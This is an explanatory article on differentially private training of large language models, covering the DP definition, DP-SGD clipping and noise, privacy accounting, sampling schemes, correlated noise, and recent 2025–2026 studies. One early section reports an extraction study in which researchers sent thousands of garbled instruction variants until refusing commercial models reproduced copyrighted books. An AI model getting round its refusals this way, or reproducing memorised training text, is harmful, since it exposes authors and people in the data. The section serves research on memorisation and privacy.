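# Differentially Private Training of Large AI Models and What It Costs

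## What it means to bound what a model reveals about one training example

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much a computation's output can depend on any one record in its input. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined it in 2006 with statistical databases in mind. In machine learning, the computation is a training run, the records are training examples, and the output is the trained model. A developer who trains with DP can prove a limit on what anybody, by any method, could learn from the model about a single example. The proof depends on adding random noise during training, which makes the model worse, more expensive to train, or both.

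A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it outputs a probability for each possible next token. The loss measures the model's prediction error, and is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. The training software computes a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter showing how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Each training step averages the gradients from a batch of examples and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

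Pretraining is the first phase, in which a developer repeats this step over billions or trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a company's support emails. The unit of computation for both is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard estimate of 6 × M × B × S × T FLOP for a training run, where M is the number of parameters, B the examples per batch, S the tokens per example and T the number of steps. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

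### How models leak their training text

Ordinary training does not limit how much one example can affect the model, and some examples leave a clear trace. A model has memorised a text when its weights encode that text, so that the model gives it an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output text from its training data, but a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract. Membership inference aims only to tell whether an example the attacker already has was in the training data. Learning this can do harm by itself if, for example, the data are the records of a clinic for one disease.

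Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, attempted extraction on four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They gave each system the opening words of a book with an instruction to continue it verbatim, and if that worked they kept asking for more. They measured the share of the book that each system reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 followed the plain instruction and produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent garbled variants of the instruction until one worked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied after 258 variants and produced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 complied after 5,179 variants and produced 4.0%, stopping at the end of the first chapter.

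Those results are at the high end. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that earlier work had found to be heavily memorised in an open-weight model, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. A famous novel also probably appears many times in web data, while a private letter may appear only once, so the risk to the letter is likely lower.

Newer models do the same with code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check on a benchmark of 500 software problems from public projects, each with its human-written fix. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task text for some problems. In one case Gemini 3 Flash did so given only the task's identifier. Another model with access to the answers wrote the prompts, so OpenAI had a judge model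 check whether the prompts in the strongest cases gave too much away.

A match has to be fairly long to be evidence of memorization. The usual test gives a model 50 tokens of training text and checks whether it produces the next 50, about 37 words, exactly. A good model may complete shorter passages correctly because the words are predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this by running the same test on text the model could not have seen. On Wikipedia, the open model OLMo 2 32B completed unseen 10-token passages about 24% as often as passages from its training data.

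This is why Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects the claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuned models reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Prospective plaintiffs in copyright cases have wanted to cite that figure, but it counts matches as short as five words, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages the models were supposed to recall. Cooper, who also co-wrote the book study above, accepts that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* contains some genuine copying, in spans of hundreds of words. Requiring exact matches, however, undercounts copying. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), many apparent failures to extract a passage are near-verbatim copies of it.

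A developer can't show that its model is safe just by attacking it and finding nothing, because a stronger attack might succeed. Membership inference attacks that use little compute often do no better than guessing on pretrained language models, and for some time it was unclear whether the models were safe or the attacks were weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to one billion parameters to run a much stronger attack, which compares how models respond to an example when their training data did or did not include it. They scored the attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training example above a random outside example, where 0.5 is guessing. Under typical training conditions the AUC peaked at 0.699, a modest signal but better than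 guessing. When they trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

Extraction tests can miss memorised text in the same way. Cooper and colleagues could support claims that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised book passages that it had as little as a 10^-27 chance of producing on a given attempt, which is far too low to find by sampling, because comparable unseen text was even less likely. Chatbots also tend not to reproduce training text under the standard tests, but Cooper recounts that Javier Rando extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT after fine-tuning it through OpenAI's public interface.

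### The definition

DP puts the requirement on the procedure that produces the output, whatever attack comes later. In the thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Desfontaines explains why this is needed with an example in which a total over a large group reveals one person's eye colour. Suppose the owner of a database of 1,000 people publishes that 100 of them have green eyes. An attacker who knows everyone's eye colour except the target's counts the green-eyed people among the other 999. If there are 99, the target has green eyes, and if there are 100, the target does not.

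The attacker doesn't need the inside knowledge if the owner answers more than one question. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of a Mr. X in a medical database. The attacker asks how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. The difference between the two answers shows whether Mr. X has the trait.

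Random noise blunts both attacks. If the owner adds a small random number to the eye-colour count, a published figure of 100.4 could easily have come from a true count of 99 or of 100, and readers still learn that about a tenth of the people have green eyes. The definition makes "could easily have come from" exact. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outcomes,

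Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] is the probability that the procedure, run on D, gives an outcome in O. Epsilon (ε) sets the largest factor, e^ε, by which one record may change that probability. At ε = 0 the factor is 1, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding the factor. Since D and D′ can swap places, these limits apply whether the record raises or lowers the probability. McKenna and colleagues mostly fix δ at 10^-8, on the order of one divided by the number of people in the data. The privacy budget is the total ε allowed for a whole training run at a fixed δ.

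Let D be a collection of 100,000 hospital letters, and D′ the same collection without one patient's letter. Let O be the set of all models that give the correct diagnosis when prompted with that patient's name. Suppose training on D′ produces such a model with a probability of 1%, by luck. If the training procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 1.1, so that e^ε is about 3, and δ = 10^-6, then training on D produces one with a probability of at most about 3%. Ordinary training guarantees no such limit, so including the letter could raise the probability from 1% to near certainty.

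The procedure must be random to protect individual records and still learn from the data. A deterministic procedure gives one fixed output for each dataset. If D and D′ give different outputs, let O contain only the output from D. O then has probability 1 under D and 0 under D′, so the inequality requires δ to be at least 1, which gives no protection. To avoid this, adding or removing one record must never change the output. Repeating such changes can turn any dataset into any other, so the procedure would give the same output for all data and learn nothing.

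Ordinary training is also random, since the software shuffles the examples and starts from random parameters, but that randomness isn't scaled to hide the largest effect one example can have. The standard private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), caps the size of each example's gradient and adds noise in proportion to the cap. The probabilities in the definition of differential privacy come only from random choices inside the procedure, so the guarantee needs no assumption about what the data look like or what the attacker believes.

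The guarantee also needs no assumption about the attack, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Any attack is a computation that takes the model, perhaps with other information, and returns a verdict such as "this letter was in the training data". Let O be the set of all models on which the attack returns that verdict. The inequality holds for every set of models, including O, so the probability of the verdict with the letter in the data is at most e^ε times its probability without the letter, plus δ. This bound holds whether the attacker samples from the model, fine-tunes it first or reads the weights directly.

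Almost all the algorithms in Dwork and Roth protect against attackers with unlimited computing power. Vadhan (2017) points out in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* that the protection extends to attackers who know their targets intimately. The proof does not cover a bug in the training code, or a second copy of the letter that the model saw in an earlier, non-private phase of training.

### What counts as one record

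The definition doesn't specify what counts as a "record", so the developer has to choose a privacy unit. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) lists sentences, paragraphs, documents and users as possible units for text. The choice matters as much as ε does, because two models with the same ε but different units can offer very different protection.

The unit of privacy for Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model pretrained with differential privacy, is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. The software splits long documents over several sequences and packs short ones together. If a patient's letter fills three sequences, each third gets the full guarantee and the letter as a whole gets a weaker one. The guarantee is also weaker for a document that enters the training mixture twice because, according to the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025), the repeated sequences count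 as separate units.

If the unit is a document, D and D′ differ by one whole letter, however long it is. This still may not protect a patient with twenty letters on file that all mention the same diagnosis, because removing one leaves nineteen. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) gives the same warning about protecting single examples when one person's examples are similar.

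If the unit is a person, all twenty letters form one record and D′ contains none of them. This requires knowing whose data is whose, which can be difficult. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) gives the example of a collection of emails. A developer can treat each email as a record or group the emails by sender, but an email may also hold private facts about its recipient. The guide still favours using a user or a larger group as the unit whenever possible.

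Protecting a larger unit takes more noise. In an example from Desfontaines, customers may each send up to five suggestions through a feedback form, and the company wants to publish the total. Hiding everything one customer sent takes five times as much noise as hiding one suggestion. Protecting users is also harder with web text because nobody has a reliable list of who wrote each page, let alone whom it is about. In the announcement *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) call the sequence a natural choice of unit for their training mixture, and say that protecting users would be better where data clearly map to users.

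### Three separate costs

Whether a developer can currently provide such a guarantee in practice depends on what they are training. Fine-tuning on a modest private dataset is a much smaller job than pretraining a billion-parameter model, which is itself tiny compared with pretraining a frontier model. At each scale, the developer has to weigh three drawbacks, and may be able to accept one but not another.

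A DP-SGD training step can take more memory and time than an ordinary one. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, which the hardware can compute for all the examples together. DP-SGD has to limit each example's gradient before averaging, and handling the examples separately can add overhead. Better software can reduce it.

Private training takes more compute and data to reach a given quality. A fixed amount of noise does less damage when averaged over more examples, so private training favours very large batches, which require more compute per step. McKenna and colleagues found that a larger compute budget sometimes reduces loss little or not at all unless the privacy budget or the number of people in the dataset grows with it.

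Even after the developer has done all that, the model still loses ability. Sinha and McKenna say VaultGemma performs roughly as well as non-private models from about five years earlier.

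## How differentially private training works and how its leakage is counted

Nearly all private training of neural networks uses DP-SGD or a close variant. Martín Abadi and six colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2016. Each training step caps every example's gradient and adds noise. The developer calculates the leakage of the whole run separately, and can do so before training starts.

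### One step of DP-SGD

At each step, the training software does the following:

1. Pick a batch of examples at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each example, which can take extra memory.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a fixed limit C, scale it down to length C. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
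5. Add noise to every entry of the sum. Each piece of noise is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the batch size, and update the parameters as if the result were an ordinary average gradient.

Take a model with only two parameters, a batch of four examples and a clipping limit of 1.

| Gradient | Length | After clipping |
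|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |
| (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| **Sum** | | **(1.5, 0.2)** |

Suppose σ is 1 and the two noise draws are −0.7 and 0.4. The noisy sum is (0.8, 0.6), and dividing by four gives (0.2, 0.15). The noise changes the step a lot because the batch has only four examples. The noise left in the average is σ divided by the batch size, here 0.25. McKenna and colleagues treat this noise-batch ratio as a better guide than σ to how well the model will learn, although σ governs privacy.

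Removing the first example changes the clipped sum from (1.5, 0.2) to (0.9, −0.6). This change has length 1, the most that clipping allows for any example. Without clipping, the change would have length 5, and another example's gradient might have length 500, so no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide every example.

Clipping without noise also fails to protect privacy. An attacker who knew the other three examples could subtract their clipped gradients from the sum and recover the remaining one, (0.6, 0.8), exactly. With the noise above, the same subtraction gives (−0.1, 1.2), which noise alone could easily produce.

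Clipping also changes the direction of the step. The original gradients add up to (3.9, 2.4), so ordinary training would move the second parameter about 60% as far as the first. After clipping, it moves only 13% as far. Examples with unusually large gradients, often the ones the model predicts worst, lose the most influence. Clipping is common in practice, and McKenna and colleagues deliberately set the limit low enough to clip most gradients.

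The last step of the list can use any standard optimiser, such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. The optimiser uses only the noisy sum, and further computation on that sum cannot reveal more about the data unless it uses the data again. Researchers call this property post-processing.

### Adding up the leakage of a whole run

Privacy proofs assume an attacker who knows everything except whether one target record was in the data. After subtracting all the other gradients, this attacker has either pure noise or noise plus the target's clipped gradient. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) shows that only the noise along the direction of the target's gradient matters, so the attacker needs to consider only a single number, however many parameters the model has. If the clipping threshold C is 1, that number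 comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, centred on 0 if the target was absent and on 1 (in the worst case) if it was present.

The natural test is to guess "present" if the reading is above 0.5. With σ = 5, this guess is wrong 46% of the time, whether the true answer is "present" or "absent", which is barely better than chance. With σ = 1 it is wrong 31% of the time, and with σ = 0.22 only about 1%. The leakage of a step therefore depends on the gap, which is the distance between the two centres measured in standard deviations, or 1/σ. The tutorial *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* describes a gap of 1 as reasonably good protection.

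The privacy proofs assume that the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every training step, even if the developer releases only the finished model. The reported figure still bounds the finished model's leakage, because the model is computed from those gradients and can't leak more than they do. The real leakage may therefore be lower than the reported figure.

The simplest way to combine the steps is to add up their values of ε and δ, which gives a valid but often very loose limit. Suppose a run has 100 steps with σ = 50, and the target is in every batch. Each step has an ε of about 0.08 at δ = 10^-7, so addition gives an ε of about 8 at δ = 10^-5. But the attacker can do no better than average the 100 readings, which reduces the noise from 50 to 5. The whole run therefore leaks exactly as much as one step with σ = 5, and its true ε at the same δ is about 0.7. The sum grows in proportion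 to the number of steps, and the factor by which it exceeds the true ε grows with the square root of that number.

Adding up the ε of each step overstates the total leakage because ε describes nearly the worst outcome of a step, and a run doesn't get that outcome every time. Some readings suggest the target is present and others suggest it is absent, so they partly cancel. A modern privacy accountant tracks the whole distribution of this evidence, measured for each possible reading as the logarithm of how much more likely that reading is with the target than without. It combines these distributions over all the steps and converts the result into an ε and a δ only at the end. The 2016 accountant summarised the distributions by their moments, and current software computes them numerically with very little overestimation.

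Developers mostly use accountants in reverse. They choose ε, δ, the batch size and the number of steps, and the software returns the least noise that meets the privacy budget. McKenna and colleagues did this with Google's open-source accounting library.

### Random batches

The example above had the target in every batch, but a batch normally holds a small fraction of the data, so most readings contain only noise. An attacker who doesn't know which batches included the target can't tell which readings to ignore.

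The proofs usually assume Poisson subsampling, which includes every example in every batch independently with the same probability q. Let P0 be the probability of some outcome when the target is not in the batch, and P1 the probability when it is. If the target is in the dataset, the overall probability is (1 − q) × P0 + q × P1. The noise ensures that P1 is at most e^ε × P0 + δ, so the overall probability is at most

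(1 − q + q × e^ε) × P0 + q × δ.

With q = 1% and e^ε = 3, the factor in front of P0 is 1.02. Random sampling therefore reduces the ε of the step from 1.1 to about 0.02 without extra noise. The reverse inequality takes a little more work to prove and gives the same limit. This holds only if the developer keeps secret which examples are in each batch.

The saving over a full run is smaller but still large. In *DP-λCGD*, Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues (2026) calculated the average error that the noise causes in the running total of the gradients. For ten passes over CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with batches of 128 and ε = 8, the error was 83.9 when the privacy accounting left out the randomness of the batches and 21.8 when it was included.

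Most training code shuffles the dataset at the start of each pass (or epoch) and cuts it into batches of equal size, instead of using Poisson subsampling. This is faster because picking examples at random from a dataset too big for memory is slow, and standard software is built for batches of a fixed size. Shuffling also uses every example in each pass, whereas Poisson subsampling with the same average batch size leaves out about 37% of them.

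Shuffling is less random than Poisson subsampling because every example appears exactly once per pass, so a target that was in the first batch can't be in the second. The steps therefore aren't independent, so the usual method of combining their leakage doesn't apply. Lynn Chua and colleagues at Google showed in 2024 that shuffled training can leak more than Poisson training with the same noise. Many developers had shuffled their data but reported the ε for Poisson subsampling, and the true ε of their models may be higher than the published one.

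Chua and colleagues also proposed a fix, truncated Poisson subsampling, which Google used for VaultGemma. The software draws a true Poisson batch and then fits it to a fixed capacity. If the batch is too small, the software adds dummy examples with zero gradients, which don't change the sum. If it is too big, the software drops the surplus. Dropping examples departs from the sampling that the proof assumes, but the developer can make it extremely rare. With an average batch of 1,000 and a capacity of 1,250, the chance of an overflow is roughly 10^-14 per step, and the accountant adds a small term for it to δ. The method wastes some computation on dummy examples and needs an extra job to prepare the batches, but the reported ε describes the sampling that actually took place.

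Another option is Balls-in-Bins sampling, which independently assigns each example to a random batch before training and reuses the same batches in every pass. Each example is used exactly once per pass, as in shuffling, but the independent assignments make the leakage easier to calculate. Dong and Ganesh (2026), in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling*, note that it still has less randomness than Poisson subsampling.

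### Noise that later steps cancel

DP-SGD adds independent noise at each step. Correlated-noise methods instead subtract part of the earlier noise in later steps. This helps because the model depends on the sum of all the updates so far, so the noise in that sum matters more than the noise in each step.

The simplest version is DP-λCGD, from the paper by Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues. At each step, the software adds fresh noise and subtracts a fraction λ of the previous step's fresh noise. With λ = 0.9, the running total contains all of the latest draw but only a tenth of each earlier one. After 1,000 steps, the total's standard deviation is 3.3 times that of a single draw, compared with 31.6 times for independent noise.

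An attacker can undo the subtraction by adding 0.9 times the first noisy gradient to the second. This cancels the old noise and leaves the second gradient, 0.9 times the first gradient, and one fresh draw of noise. A target that took part only in the first step now appears twice, and it appears again, more faintly, in each later step. To give the same guarantee, the software must therefore make every draw about 2.3 times as large. The noise in the running total is then 7.6 instead of 31.6, still a reduction of about three quarters. This calculation assumes a single pass over the data and does not count any privacy gained from random batches.

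More elaborate versions cancel noise from many earlier steps, using a matrix that lists how much of each old draw to subtract at each new step. In model training, this approach is often called DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader). Researchers first developed it for cases in which they couldn't sample batches at random, such as training on users' phones, where the phones available at any moment are not a random selection. Google has used correlated noise this way for its phone keyboard, Gboard.

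The drawback is the memory needed to store old noise so that the software can subtract it later. Each draw of noise has as many entries as the model has parameters, so one draw for a one-billion-parameter model takes 4 GB at four bytes per entry. An early method for training with several passes over the data had to store a draw for every step of the run. Banded matrix factorisation restricts the matrix to a limited number of non-zero diagonals, or bands. A matrix with 64 bands needs 63 stored draws, which take about 250 GB for the same model. This is manageable when spread over many processors but a serious burden on a few.

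DP-λCGD regenerates the previous noise instead of storing it. The pseudorandom generator that produces the noise gives the same numbers again if it restarts from the same internal state, so the software saves only that state, which takes a few bytes. For BERT-Large, a language model with 340 million parameters, this made training about 2% slower than DP-SGD, while keeping the old noise in main memory and copying it over made training 70% slower. The usual generators are not cryptographically secure, which weakens the privacy guarantee in principle, but ordinary DP-SGD software generally has the same weakness.

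Cancelling only the latest draw gives up some of the benefit. Kalinin, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Square Roots*, extended the method to cancel parts of several recent draws, which the software can still regenerate. In one setting it cancels half of the last draw, an eighth of the one before and a sixteenth of the one before that. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 categories, and measured the percentage of test images it classified correctly.

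| Method | Earlier draws used | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 0 | 49.3 | 64.5 | 12.0 | 24.7 |
| DP-λCGD | 1 | 49.1 | 65.1 | 12.1 | 26.4 |
| Longer window | 3 | 49.1 | 65.8 | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| Longer window | 63 | 48.6 | 68.5 | 11.6 | 30.6 |

The longest window adds four points on CIFAR-10 and six on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8, but there is no gain at ε = 0.5. Each figure is the average of three runs, with a margin of error of mostly one to three points, so the gains from the short windows could be due to chance. When the same researchers fine-tuned a language model to classify film reviews, all the methods did about equally well.

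The gains disappear at low ε because correlated noise makes it harder to benefit from random batches. DP-SGD gets the full benefit of Poisson subsampling, which is greatest when the noise is large. Correlated noise makes the steps depend on each other, so the usual proofs no longer apply and researchers have had to find other sampling schemes. One of them, cyclic Poisson, splits the dataset into several parts and draws each batch from one part. Keeping the batch size the same then requires including each example with a higher probability, which reduces the benefit of subsampling.

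Dong and Ganesh propose a scheme that draws from the whole dataset but skips any example used in the last few steps. They calculate its leakage by simulation, drawing many random outputs of the run, computing how much more likely each was with the target than without it, and averaging the results to estimate δ. Because the estimate has some error, the developer has to add slightly more noise as a safety margin. In tests on CIFAR images, the new scheme beat the older ones at high ε, but cyclic Poisson did better at low ε, which Dong and Ganesh attribute to the safety margin.

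### A minimum amount of noise

Correlated noise and better privacy accountants reduce the noise needed for a given privacy guarantee. Ertan and van Dijk proved a limit on such reductions for DP-SGD. If a developer trains for one shuffled pass of M updates, either the noise multiplier σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or the run leaks a substantial amount.

The proof uses an attack in which the attacker has one reading per update, measured in standard deviations of the noise. All M readings are pure noise if the target was absent, but if it was present, one of them, at an unknown position, is higher by 1/σ. The attacker guesses "present" if the largest reading is above 1/σ. When the target is present, its own reading exceeds this threshold half the time. When it is absent, the attacker is wrong only if at least one of the M noise readings exceeds the threshold. The largest of these is typically no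 more than about √(2 ln M), so false alarms are rare once 1/σ is above that level.

For VaultGemma, one pass over the data is about 24,500 updates, which gives a noise threshold of 0.22. At that noise level, the attack detects at least half of the targets that are present and raises a false alarm about 8% of the time. Ertan and van Dijk's general formula turns this into an ε of at least about 1. The two rates imply a slightly higher lower bound of about 1.8, since 50% is roughly six times 8% and ln 6 is about 1.8. With Poisson subsampling the threshold is the same, but the attack is weaker because the target may never enter a batch.

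So the theorem rules out combining very low noise with very low ε. A developer who trained for 24,500 shuffled updates with σ = 0.1 and reported ε = 0.5 would have made a mistake. The theorem does not apply to VaultGemma, whose σ of 0.61 was well above the threshold.

Being above the threshold doesn't show that a model is private, either. Ertan and van Dijk ran an accountant for shuffled training with σ exactly at the threshold. For CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, ε was at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25, so large that the guarantees are close to worthless. The evidence for VaultGemma's guarantee is its own accounting, which uses its sampling rate and number of steps.

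Ertan and van Dijk also argue that noise at the threshold harms accuracy in practice. In their experiments, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.2% to 43.4% after 25 passes through the data. On a news classification task with a 136-million-parameter language model, it reduced accuracy from 91.4% to 82.6%. The threshold falls very slowly as the dataset grows, and is still 0.17 for 5.8 billion images in batches of 256.

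These losses, both measured with batches of 128, reflect the small batch size more than the threshold. When the researchers used batches of 512 on CIFAR-10, the threshold rose from 0.29 to 0.33, yet private accuracy rose from 43.4% to 61.9% because each batch spread the noise over four times as many examples. VaultGemma's batches held hundreds of thousands of sequences. The researchers also chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, in runs without noise and reused it for the private runs. McKenna and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls as the noise increases, so better tuning might have recovered some of the loss. Ertan and van Dijk say that their result does not make private learning infeasible.

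### Dividing by the batch size

A second challenge from 2026 concerns the division in the last step of DP-SGD. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that this division cannot be treated as harmless post-processing whenever the divisor depends on the data. Privacy accounting methods usually analyse the noisy sum and treat the division as harmless. Christian Lebeda and colleagues had raised the problem in 2025 without analysing it fully.

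Suppose the software divides by the expected batch size, which is q times the number of records N. The definition of DP in the previous section compares a dataset with the same dataset plus one record. The divisor is q × N without the extra record and q × (N + 1) with it, so the noise in the average is very slightly smaller when the record is included. This difference is too small to detect from one entry of the gradient. But a model has millions of entries, each with its own noise, and an attacker who measures the spread of the noise across all of them may be able to tell which divisor the software used, and therefore whether the extra record was there.

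This matters when the attacker can tell the two noise levels apart. They differ by a proportion of about 1/N, and with n parameters the attacker can measure the noise level to within a proportion of about 1/√(2n). As a rough estimate, the gap is therefore about √(2n)/N times the measurement error per step, and over a run it grows with the square root of the number of steps.

| Parameters | Records | Steps | Gap over the whole run |
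|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 4 | 1 | about 430 |
| 1.5 million | 60,000 | 1,000 | about 0.9 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 1,000 | about 14 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 100,000 | about 0.001 |

The first row is close to what Wang and colleagues tested. They ran single steps of four published private training methods on datasets of four and five images, 10,000 times for each result, and in all four methods found more leakage than the standard analysis allows. They chose tiny datasets because the effect is strongest there and their test is too slow for large ones. The third row is like fine-tuning a whole language model on a modest private dataset, where the effect would break the guarantee. The last row is roughly the scale of VaultGemma, where the effect is negligible.

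Whether dividing by the expected batch size breaks the privacy guarantee depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Many recent papers, including those by Ertan and van Dijk, by Dong and Ganesh, and both papers by Kalinin and colleagues, replace a record with an empty one whose gradient is always zero, instead of adding or removing a record. Both datasets then have the same size and therefore the same divisor, so the division is ordinary post-processing and the reported guarantee holds. The tutorial on correlated noise replaces the record with a different real one, which also keeps the size fixed. This is a stricter comparison, because swapping (3, 4) for (−3, −4) in the toy batch changes the clipped sum by 2 instead of 1, and hiding that change takes twice the noise. Two models with the same ε may therefore have different protection if their developers defined neighbours differently.

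The extra leakage that Wang and colleagues found in this case is limited to the size of the dataset, because the averaged gradient contains only the noisy sum and that size. This doesn't matter if the developer is willing to publish the exact number of records, but the reported ε is too low if they have promised to hide it.

Some software divides by the actual size of each batch instead. This is harder to defend under any choice of neighbours, because a larger batch is more likely to contain the target. The effect is slight when batches are large. Wang and colleagues prove that leakage exceeds the standard limit when every batch contains the whole dataset. For smaller batches, their theory shows only that it might, and the evidence that it does comes from the tests on tiny datasets.

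Wang and colleagues also checked old versions of Opacus, Meta's widely used library for private training. An early version divided by the actual batch size, later ones by the expected size, and the most recent ones by the expected size rounded down to a whole number. An earlier bug report on Opacus had described an ε of about 2.5 on a small dataset where the library reported 1.2, but no such problem on large datasets. Wang and colleagues dispute that large datasets are unaffected. Rounding makes the worst case worse because, although most new records leave the rounded number unchanged, one that raises it from 999 to 1,000 changes the divisor by 0.1%, however large the dataset is.

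The developer can fix this by always dividing by a constant chosen before looking at the data. The divisor is then the same for any two neighbouring datasets, so the standard analysis of the noisy sum applies. This fix doesn't reduce accuracy or add computing time.

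## What the guarantee rules out and what it lets through

VaultGemma's guarantee has ε = 2, so one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e², or about 7.4. How well this protects a patient or an author depends on what the attacker already knows and wants to find out. The first calculations below leave out the small allowance δ, which matters in a few places later.

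### How far an attacker's suspicion can move

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's letter was in the training data, or odds of 1 to 1. After examining the model, the attacker should multiply these odds by how much more likely the observed result is with the letter than without it. This factor is at most 7.4, so the odds rise to at most 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach only 7%.

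The same factor limits how well an attack can separate members of the training data from non-members. An attack that falsely flags 0.1% of non-members can catch at most 0.74% of members. One that falsely flags 10% could catch up to 74%. At ε = 8 the factor is about 3,000, and even an attack that falsely flags only 0.1% of non-members could catch nearly every member.

These figures apply to whether the letter was in the training data. An attacker who already knows it was may want to learn which of two diagnoses it contains. VaultGemma's accounting compares a real sequence with an empty one, so switching between two versions of the letter takes two steps, removing one and adding the other. Each step can change the odds by a factor of up to 7.4. The combined factor is up to about 55, which could raise a 50% suspicion to 98%.

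### The same limit in bits

Researchers also measure leakage in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds. A factor of e^ε is ε/ln 2 bits, or 2.9 bits at ε = 2. No single outcome can give more evidence than this about whether an example was present.

The average is lower because some outcomes point the wrong way. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, bounded the mutual information between a record and the output, which is the average amount that the output reveals about the record to an attacker who knows all the other records. When δ is 0, their bound simplifies to

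ε × (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1),

measured in nats, which are bits multiplied by ln 2. For ε = 2 this gives 1.52 nats, or 2.2 bits.

A VaultGemma training sequence can hold far more than that. The model's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so each token can carry up to 18 bits, and a sequence of 1,024 tokens can carry up to 18,400 bits. Real text carries much less because it is predictable, but even at 3 bits per token the sequence would hold about 3,000 bits.

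A positive δ permits rare failures that barely change the average leak. Cuff and Yu give the example of a procedure that publishes a record in full with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing, which satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10^-10, this procedure would leak about two millionths of a bit per sequence on average. But VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens of data make about 12.7 billion sequences, and applying the procedure to each would publish one or two in full. DP-SGD doesn't fail this way because its noise follows a normal distribution. Larger leaks become steadily less likely, and the same run also satisfies the definition with a larger ε and a smaller δ.

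*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) also calculates the average leakage of a DP-SGD run directly from the sampling rate q, the noise multiplier σ and the number of steps, without going through ε. When q is small, each step adds roughly q² × (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/2 nats. VaultGemma's training ran for 100,000 steps with σ = 0.61, and each step's batch included a given sequence with a probability of about 1 in 24,500. The total leakage comes to about 0.0016 bits, less than a thousandth of the 2.2 bits that ε = 2 allows.

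A standard inequality turns this average into a limit on the accuracy of membership inference. If half of the candidates were in the training data, the best possible attack on a model with VaultGemma's settings would be right about 51% of the time. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 88%, because that is the most certainty any single result could justify, and an attacker would almost never see a result that convincing.

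### Why reconstruction is easier to block

Membership inference requires only one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Reconstructing a record requires enough bits to distinguish it from everything else it might have been. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) used this difference to bound the chance of reconstruction. If an attacker who hasn't seen the model has probability κ of guessing the record closely enough, an attacker with the model has probability at most κ × e^ε + δ of reconstructing it that closely.

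This follows from the definition, which limits how much adding a record to the data can change the probability of any outcome, including a correct reconstruction. An attacker can only guess at a record that was not in the data.

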